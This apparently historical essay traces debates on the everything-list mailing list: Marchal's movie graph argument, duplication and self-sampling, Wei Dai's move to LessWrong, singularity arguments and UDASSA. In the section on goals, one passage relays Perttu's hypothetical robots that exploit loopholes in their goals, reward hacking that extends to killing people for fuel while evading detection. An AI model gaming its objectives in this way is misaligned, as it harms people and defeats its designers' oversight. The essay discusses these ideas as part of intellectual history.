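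Another member, Jason Resch, tried in October 2013 to avoid the ambiguity of pronouns by copying the surroundings too. An AI in a simulated field watches a ball. The simulation splits in two, and the ball turns red in one branch and blue in the other. After eight rounds of splitting there are 256 branches. The ball has come up the same colour every time in only two of them, and has come up red three to five times in 182. Nearly every version of the AI remembers a sequence that looks like coin tosses, and anyone else in its branch would agree about the colours. Meeker thought "the AI" was as ambiguous as "you". In his view, the idea of a person is a useful model only as long as nobody is duplicated.

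Marchal replied that his argument needs no theory of personal identity, only the premise that people survive the procedure. That premise determines which continuations there are, but not how likely each one is. Resch's branches look like coin tosses only if each one has equal weight, and Marchal described the probability of 1/2 in step 3 as a simplification.

### Whether consciousness needs physical activity

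Step 8 rests on the movie graph argument, which the 2004 paper only sketches. Marchal presented it in full on the list in November 2008. It argues against physical supervenience, the view that an experience depends on what a brain or computer is physically doing at a given time and place. On this view, any two systems that go through the same physical activity must have the same experience.

In the opening story from Marchal (2008), Alice has an artificial brain made of logic gates. The gates fail during a maths exam, but by a very unlikely coincidence, particles from a distant explosion strike each one just when its missing signal should have arrived, and Alice passes. A gate works the same way wherever its signals come from, so it seems she was conscious throughout, rather than a zombie who behaved normally but felt nothing. Standish agreed that she was conscious, provided that the output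 gates still worked.

Marchal (2008) then removed the need for luck in *MGA 2*. Alice is now dreaming, so her brain needs no input and produces no output. Engineers have flattened her brain into a sheet of gates that signal to one another with light, and they film the sheet during the dream. Later the gates break. The engineers restart the dream and project the film onto the sheet, so that each gate gets the light its neighbours would have sent. By the reasoning of the exam story, Alice is still dreaming, even if every gate has failed and only the film is running.

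Marchal (2008) argued in *MGA 3* that if a part does nothing during a particular run, removing it can't affect that run. We can therefore cut a larger and larger hole in the screen until no screen is left. He argued that we can remove the film in the same way. In a second version, someone lays the frames out beside a railway line with a lamp behind each, and passengers on a moving train see a film. The dream doesn't need an audience, so we can remove the train, and then the lamps. That leaves a motionless strip of film, and physical supervenience implies that Alice's dream depends on it. Marchal found this absurd. Since he was assuming computationalism, he gave up physical supervenience and attached the dream to the computation itself, wherever in arithmetic it occurs.

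The natural objection is that a film doesn't compute anything. If one machine applies "and" to a pair of values and another applies "or", both return "true" when both values are true, but they would have behaved differently if the values had differed. A brain would also have responded to a different input, which a film can't do.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who published a similar argument independently in 1989, answered this with a machine called Olympia, which replays a recording of a conscious machine called Klara. Maudlin attaches a spare Klara to every step of the recording, ready to take over if anything differs from it. Nothing does, so the spares never move. Olympia can now respond correctly to whatever might have happened instead. If that is what makes it conscious, we could switch its consciousness on and off by connecting and disconnecting machines that do nothing.

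In *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Standish (2016) found a gap in this answer. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, everything that might have happened does happen in some branch. The recording goes wrong in some branches and a spare Klara takes over, so the spares are not idle. A materialist can then say that consciousness depends on physical activity across the whole multiverse. Standish concluded that computationalism and materialism conflict only in a single, classical-like universe too small to run the dovetailer.

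In his view, this doesn't save primitive matter, because a multiverse contains at least every possible human experience and is therefore large enough for step 7. Those experiences would be the same whether the computer was made of silicon, Babbage's gears or pebbles moved about by a child. Nobody inside can see past what Standish calls the "Turing curtain", so primitive matter, even if it exists, has no influence on what we observe.

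I would expect a materialist to resist this last move, since two multiverses could contain the same experiences in very different proportions.

If physical law fixes those proportions, matter still helps determine what we should expect to see. Standish allowed only for "a subtle departure" from the dovetailer's own measure.

Standish also had doubts about the story of the film. When LizR (2015), in *The MGA revisited*, asked the list for help with a draft of Standish's paper, Standish said that Marchal's argument works only if a conscious recording is absurd. He had no opinion on whether it is, and called the argument's reliance on this a "rather serious flaw". Bruce Kellett saw nothing absurd in a conscious recording. He said that if past and future are equally real, we are conscious recordings. Marchal replied that a film describes a computation without carrying one out, which is why you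 can't interview James Bond by talking to the screen. He also guessed that nobody would let a doctor replace their brain with a recording of their future experiences. If a film only describes a computation, a computationalist has a good reason to deny that it is conscious. But a materialist also has a reason to say that Alice stopped dreaming when the film took over from the gates, and the argument then depends on Maudlin's idle machines.

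### Meeker: conscious of what?

In 2008 Meeker was willing to call the projected film conscious, but he added that its meaning came from Alice's life among real mushrooms and caterpillars. In the thread *Primitive Awareness and Symmetry* (2012), he favoured the psychologist Julian Jaynes's suggestion that we think with the same brain regions that we perceive with, and that consciousness is a by-product of this double use. Evolution tends to produce makeshift but efficient solutions of this kind.

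By March 2015 Meeker had turned his remark about the film into an objection to the whole argument. He wrote that to be conscious is to be conscious of something, and that thoughts have meaning only by reference to an external world in which the thinker might act. Marchal's doctor replaces your brain but leaves your surroundings the same, and it is easy to forget how much they contribute. Meeker thought the surroundings might have to include our evolutionary history.

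Meeker accepted that the world could be simulated rather than physical, as long as the simulation included enough of it. Marchal had already noted in 2008 that to convince Meeker he would have to count the relevant part of the environment as part of a "generalized brain". Meeker replied that the result is then no longer radical. It means only that a simulated world can contain beings who are conscious of that world and for whom things happen, even if the machinery looks inert to us.

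Quentin Anciaux, another regular, objected that a program gets information about the world only through its inputs. If we run it again with the same inputs, it can't distinguish the two runs, so either both are conscious or neither is. Meeker replied that the same sequence of states could amount to two different thoughts in two different settings, much as one set of equations can describe two physical systems. Anciaux's argument is strong against the idea that a replay feels different from the inside, but weaker against Meeker's claim about meaning, because two runs could feel the same and be about different things. Marchal's argument depends only on how the runs feel, though, so Meeker's objection damages it only if experience depends on what a thought is about.

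### Whether the derivation can be tested

Kellett's main objection was about physics. The dovetailer runs programs in which he becomes lighter than air and floats around the room, and others in which the laws of physics change from one instant to the next, yet we never see such things. This is the old white rabbit problem, which Meeker said Marchal admitted he had not solved. Stathis Papaioannou suggested that nobody could think coherently in a world without stable laws. Kellett answered that we could easily survive a few miracles, and that worlds with a few miracles vastly outnumber worlds with none.

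Standish's paper has an appendix that proposes a measure. For a class α of programs that carry out equivalent computations for their first k steps, it is

μ(α) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that eventually runs a member of α.

This is close to the universal distribution that Finney had defended, and it also favours whatever short programs produce. Standish holds that it does not depend on the choice of universal machine. If he is right, one of Dai's complaints from 2007 does not apply to it.

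Marchal instead asked what a machine can prove about itself. Proving a statement p isn't enough to make p a certain prediction, because in a state with no continuations every statement is true "in all continuations", even 0 = 1. So Marchal also requires p to be consistent with what the machine can prove. He used the same rule for the coffee, where he required at least one continuation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the extra condition holds, and certainty therefore obeys a different logic from proof. Marchal then limits p to the kind of statement the dovetailer can verify, and compares the resulting logic with quantum logic, which describes the yes-or-no results of quantum measurements.

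Marchal found a resemblance to quantum logic, and in 2004 called it the "embryo" of a confirmation. In LizR's thread he still described it as only the beginning of a solution that might fail. His result covers only what has probability one, so it gives no odds for anything uncertain, which is most of what quantum mechanics predicts. Physicists also had quantum logic long before Marchal derived anything like it. Meeker pointed out in Marchal's defence that the many-worlds interpretation has a similar gap, since it too could produce noise unless someone derives or assumes Born's rule, which turns the quantum wavefunction into probabilities.

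Marchal has always said the theory can be tested by working out the physics that computationalism implies and comparing it with the physics we observe. But in March 2015 he wrote that a mismatch would mean we had detected an "oracle", a source of information from outside our computations. The oracle might be matter, or our descendants running a simulation to fool us. We therefore could not tell from a failed test whether computationalism was false.

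## What passed between the two venues, and whether the list drifted

Dai had been posting on LessWrong for eleven months before he told the everything-list where he had gone. He first showed a draft of the announcement to LessWrong's readers. Nobody objected, though one reader thought it was a bad idea to send newcomers to all of the Sequences, the site's long series of introductory essays.

Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, began by reporting that Tegmark had joined the advisory board of the Singularity Institute. The technological singularity is the point at which AIs able to improve their own design would advance technology faster than anyone could predict. Bostrom was already on the board, and Schmidhuber had spoken at the 2009 Singularity Summit. These were the three people whose papers Dai had cited in the list's founding invitation. Dai had also visited the institute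 for a small workshop on decision theory, where people liked the idea of an ensemble of all universes. Many of them had been following the list for years. Dai gave no names or numbers, but this is the best evidence that the list had an audience among AI researchers.

Dai linked nine of his LessWrong posts, written between August and December 2009. The first set out updateless decision theory. Others applied it to anthropic reasoning and to a driver who can't remember whether he has passed one of two identical exits. The rest dealt with Born's rule, anticipation and faith, the line between beliefs and values, Bayesian updating, the moral status of identical copies, and what probabilities are. The post on updating used a result by Paolo Ghirardato, who gave axioms under which an agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility with Bayesian updating. Dai pointed out that one of these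 axioms fails in counterfactual mugging and in the driver's problem. By February 2018 readers had left 751 comments on the nine posts, according to the counts in the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

Dai had gone to LessWrong to reach a different audience and found that he preferred the format. Readers could vote on posts and comments, members kept to fairly strict standards of clarity and logic, and threaded comments made discussions easier to follow. He planned to spend most of his time there and invited the list to join him. But he warned that LessWrong's members expected newcomers to know the state of the art in human rationality before posting, and especially before arguing with anyone. Newcomers were to know about Bayesianism, the research on cognitive biases, and Aumann's theorem that rational people who share a prior cannot knowingly disagree.

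### The replies

Eight people sent 28 replies between 15 March and 1 May. Only the first reply was about LessWrong, none mentioned decision theory, and Dai did not write again in the thread.

John Mikes replied first, after reading one of Yudkowsky's essays and the comments under it. He found the essay "frightening" but exciting, and the discussion "mediocre", especially with the points beside each comment. Dai had listed voting as an advantage, but it put off Mikes, the only member who reported trying the site. Mikes promised to go back with an open mind.

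Nearly three weeks later a newcomer called Skeletori, who later signed as Sami Perttu, posted an argument in the thread against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI gets better at improving itself and so improves faster and faster. Perttu argued that self-improvement is a search through a huge space of possible designs that can only proceed by trial and error and rules of thumb. If intelligence has no simple description, no simple rule will find more of it. Such searches tend to make quick progress and then stall for a long time. Perttu saw the scientific community as another such search, and wanted more than a few plotted data points before believing that technology must accelerate.

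Jason Resch defended acceleration, arguing that faster processing produces knowledge faster and that some of that knowledge goes into building faster processors. He imagined a program that evolves better chip designs, then moves onto the best chip it has found and evolves designs faster there. Perttu agreed that this would work for a while, but joked that the next 1% improvement would then take ten billion years. Resch answered that a design so hard to improve must be close to the best that physics allows. That doesn't follow, because a search can also stall far from the best answer, which was Perttu's point. Resch's better argument was that evolution got from lemurs to humans in a couple of million generations without aiming at computing power. Perttu replied with the anthropic argument that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence did evolve, so our own history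 is little evidence of how easily it evolves.

They came closer to agreeing about uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Resch calculated that if uploaded people ran a million times faster than biological ones, they would live through about 2,700 years in a day. To everyone else, this would look like runaway intelligence. Perttu accepted this and admitted misunderstanding what people meant by the singularity. Resch also linked to a short story on LessWrong to illustrate what a large staff of copied minds might achieve. It is the only link to the site in any of the replies.

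Perttu then described how an employer might exploit such minds. The employer trains a digital worker, lets it rest, and runs the next eight-hour shift repeatedly from the same saved state. Each run produces a day's work, and only one of the resulting minds goes home. The worker never feels it has worked more than eight hours, but Perttu noted that it might still object because nearly all of its total existence would be work.

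This is a practical form of the list's old dispute about self-sampling. If the employer runs each shift a thousand times, the worker's day contains 8,000 hours of work and 16 hours of everything else, so under absolute self-sampling a random moment has a 99.8% chance of being spent at work. Under relative self-sampling, the minds that the employer deletes have no next moment, so the worker should expect to go home at the end of every shift. One of Dai's nine posts was about whether identical copies matter morally, and it would have been an obvious one to mention here. Resch instead wrote about the end of money and armies in virtual worlds, and nobody took up the question of the copies.

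### Goals, competence and environments

When asked how to program an AI to become more intelligent, Resch suggested breeding programs and selecting those that did best on general tests, such as finding short proofs, predicting the next item in a pattern and compressing data. Perttu thought these tests useful, but warned that an AI would exploit any loophole in the test or reward its designers gave it. A robot whose goal is to stay alive might turn people into biofuel. A robot might also learn to stand where its vision system would not recognise a human, and then kill the human for fuel. AI researchers now call this reward hacking. Perttu suspected that what people want from a general AI is very specific and complex, and asked whether any simple goal would do.

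People on LessWrong had already been arguing that human values are complex. Dai accepted this in a January 2010 post there, which drew 198 comments, but denied that complex values must lead to a complex future. Dai argued that most of what people value doesn't grow with the resources available, so the few things that do could come to dominate. Perttu's question was the closest the thread came to the concerns of LessWrong, the site Dai was recommending, and no one in the thread pointed this out.

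Meeker agreed with Perttu and went further, concluding that "intelligence is only relative to an environment". The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had argued that we cannot justify reasoning from past cases to future ones, although all our beliefs depend on it. Meeker wondered whether humans have general intelligence at all, or only the kind that suits a world with these regularities. We can see and manipulate objects, but not quantum fields. Meeker raised a similar objection to Marchal's argument in 2015.

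Marchal separated intelligence from competence. He defined intelligence as the ability to examine oneself, and he said any "Löbian" machine, a universal machine that knows it is universal, has this ability. Humans and some formal systems of arithmetic are Löbian by this definition, so Marchal placed the singularity in the past. Perttu asked whether such a machine would first have to prove itself incorruptible before it could trust its own reasoning about the world. Marchal replied that the machine can prove that it can't prove itself incorruptible.

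Marchal used "competence" to mean the range of functions for which a machine can find a program by looking at examples. Two learning machines can be "uncomputably more competent" than one, and from this he inferred that the idea of a singularity made no sense. The mathematics bears on whether a best possible learner exists, but Resch and Perttu were arguing about how quickly machines might improve, which doesn't depend on there being a best one.

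On 30 April Perttu returned with a list of political worries, among them a race between the great powers to digitise brains. Marchal doubted that digitising a brain would be so easy. He said that the glial cells around the neurons also seemed to process information, and that they outnumbered the neurons a thousand to one. Perttu answered that there are about as many glial cells as neurons. He said the main source for projections about brain emulation was a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, which Dai had mentioned as LessWrong's sponsor.

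The thread also supports Dai's complaint about the format. Perttu twice posted just to restore its subject line, and asked members to copy their replies about intelligence into another thread. Mikes complained that he couldn't tell who was answering whom. Nearly seven weeks after Dai's announcement, Mikes asked what "TS" stood for. He had found some fifty meanings on Wikipedia and guessed T. S. Eliot. Quentin Anciaux guessed "Technological Singularity", Marchal half-seriously suggested "Turing simulable", and Standish explained that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had borrowed "singularity" from the physics of black holes.

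### An old list idea comes back on LessWrong

The clearest case of an idea passing from the list to LessWrong is the view Dai had given up. Dai seems to have first proposed combining the universal distribution with absolute self-sampling on 21 January 1999, in a thread about consciousness. People later shortened this to UDASSA. In a 2007 reply to Dai, Marchal had asked the list to write "UDist" for the distribution because newcomers might confuse "UD" with Marchal's universal dovetailer, but the shorter form remained in use.

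Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later worked on AI safety, put forward much the same view on LessWrong in April 2011. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, he had apparently reinvented it. Dai, who had originated the idea, commented that the two of them had a lot of similar ideas, that this had been his main approach to anthropic reasoning until he "gave it up in favor of UDT", and that an account of it already existed. Christiano then seems to have edited the post to include what Dai had told him.

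People kept writing about the view after the discussion in which it arose had ended. *UDASSA*, LessWrong's index page for the topic, defines it partly in Finney's words and lists Christiano's *The Absolute Self-Selection Assumption* (11 April 2011) and later essays by Joe Carlsmith and Jacob Falkovich. One objection on LessWrong was that UDASSA weights observer-moments but has no good way to turn those weights into expectations about what will happen to you next. For example, if someone copies you and then copies the copy, it doesn't tell you which of the three people you should expect to become. Members of the list had argued over the same gap when they debated the absolute and relative rules.

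Dai also reposted to LessWrong the two messages that made his 2007 case against the view. He explained in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* that the list was public but he couldn't work out how to link to a message so that non-members could read it. The same post contains an idea for improving UDT that Dai had first sent to a private mailing list in January 2011. Some of the work on decision theory was therefore not visible on the everything-list or to most LessWrong readers.

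Few other cross-references are known. A search of LessWrong for Marchal's name found no discussion of his argument, though a single search could easily miss one. It is also unknown how often list members mentioned UDT after 2010. In March 2010 Dai linked posts for them and no one in that thread replied about the posts, but the archive is too large to generalize from one thread.

### Did the list drift?

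The timeline contains no thread that Dai started on the list after March 2010. It mostly leaves out replies, so he may have kept posting in other people's threads. But when Marchal, Clark, Resch and Meeker discussed duplication in 2013 and 2015, they argued about expectation and identity, and none of them tried to work out what a duplicated person should do.

Thirteen threads from other years suggest that the list's subject changed. They came from searches rather than a complete index of any month, so they can't show what share of the list each subject took up.

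Seven of them date from before 2010, and four of these are about measure, probability or survival. In January 2001 Marchal and Schmidhuber argued over whether the dovetailer generates all the real numbers, which are uncountable. Two years later George Levy argued that you should calculate probabilities for yourself on the assumption that you stay alive, while another member thought people must also allow for the chance of dying. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) discussed a problem Dai had raised, that the distribution gives zero probability to a device that could tell whether any given program will stop. Standish and Mallah argued about quantum immortality in February 2009.

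The other three early threads are about computation and the mind. Marchal presented the dovetailer argument in January 2000. *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind* (Scurfield, 2005) brought the list a version of Maudlin's argument that used a tape instead of the original's water troughs. *MGA 1* (Marchal, 2008) began the story of Alice and her failing brain.

All six of the later threads are about consciousness:

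- In July 2011 Mazer and Craig Weinberg discussed what would follow from replacing a neuron with a device whose neighbours "can't tell the difference".
- alexalex (2011), in *An analogy for Qualia*, offered a long essay making fun of people who agree with one another about experiences that they define as private.
- Suydam (2012), in *for Craig*, asked Weinberg why he tied experience to electromagnetism and not to the nuclear forces as well.
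- Clough (2012), in *Dennett and others on qualia*, posted extracts from Wikipedia about the felt quality of experience.
- In *Continuous Game of Life* (2012), a member asked when the drifting blobs in a computer simulation begin to have experiences. Marchal thought it meaningless to ask whether such things are alive, since his usual definition, having a reproductive cycle, also covers cigarettes and stars.
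- In March 2015 LizR reopened the movie graph argument.

In this sample the list moved from measure towards consciousness. The sample contains no thread about decision theory from either period, so it can't show a move away from that subject. Dai's own threads make the claim of a drift doubtful. Of the 38 he started on the list, only three have "decision theory" in the title, one from March 1998 and two from 2002. Two others have "consciousness" in the title, both from 1999. Decision theory was mostly Dai's own project, though a few members such as Finney and Nelson were willing to argue about it with him.

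Dai was already starting few threads on the everything-list before he moved to LessWrong. He started 30 of his 38 threads there before the end of 2002. From 2003 to 2008 he started seven there and twelve on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity that Yudkowsky had founded. In 2008 he started none on the everything-list and three on SL4, which were about proving your source code to others and whether agents should trade or merge. LessWrong then took over from SL4 as well, and Dai published 24 posts on LessWrong in 2009.

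The regulars were also discussing the philosophy of mind when his announcement arrived. Two days later Standish and Papaioannou were discussing whether replacing a single neuron could abolish a person's consciousness. Standish didn't see why not, since removing one link can disconnect a network. Papaioannou answered that you could then replace the neuron bit by bit too, until a single particle made the difference between a conscious person and a zombie.

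The list stayed active after Dai left. The Mail Archive, which keeps a public copy of the list's messages, numbers each one. The numbers had reached 41,589 in late October 2013, 65,098 in early July 2015 and 74,827 in August 2018. They rise with the dates, which is consistent with the archive numbering messages in order of arrival. If it does, members sent about 1,160 messages a month between the first two dates and about 260 a month between the last two.

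No exact figure is available for March 2010, but traffic seems to have been fairly low from then until late July 2011, when Marchal (2011) was explaining to a member that a person owns a brain rather than being one. Traffic from 2013 to 2015 was certainly unusually high. If the numbering goes back to the list's founding, the average up to October 2013 was about 220 messages a month. Even if the archive missed the first seven years, the average would be only about 390. The list was therefore far busier in the middle of the dispute over duplication than it had been, on average, during the years when Dai was starting threads there. By August 2018 traffic had dropped well below that peak, and Marchal was teaching Resch combinatory logic through a series of exercises.
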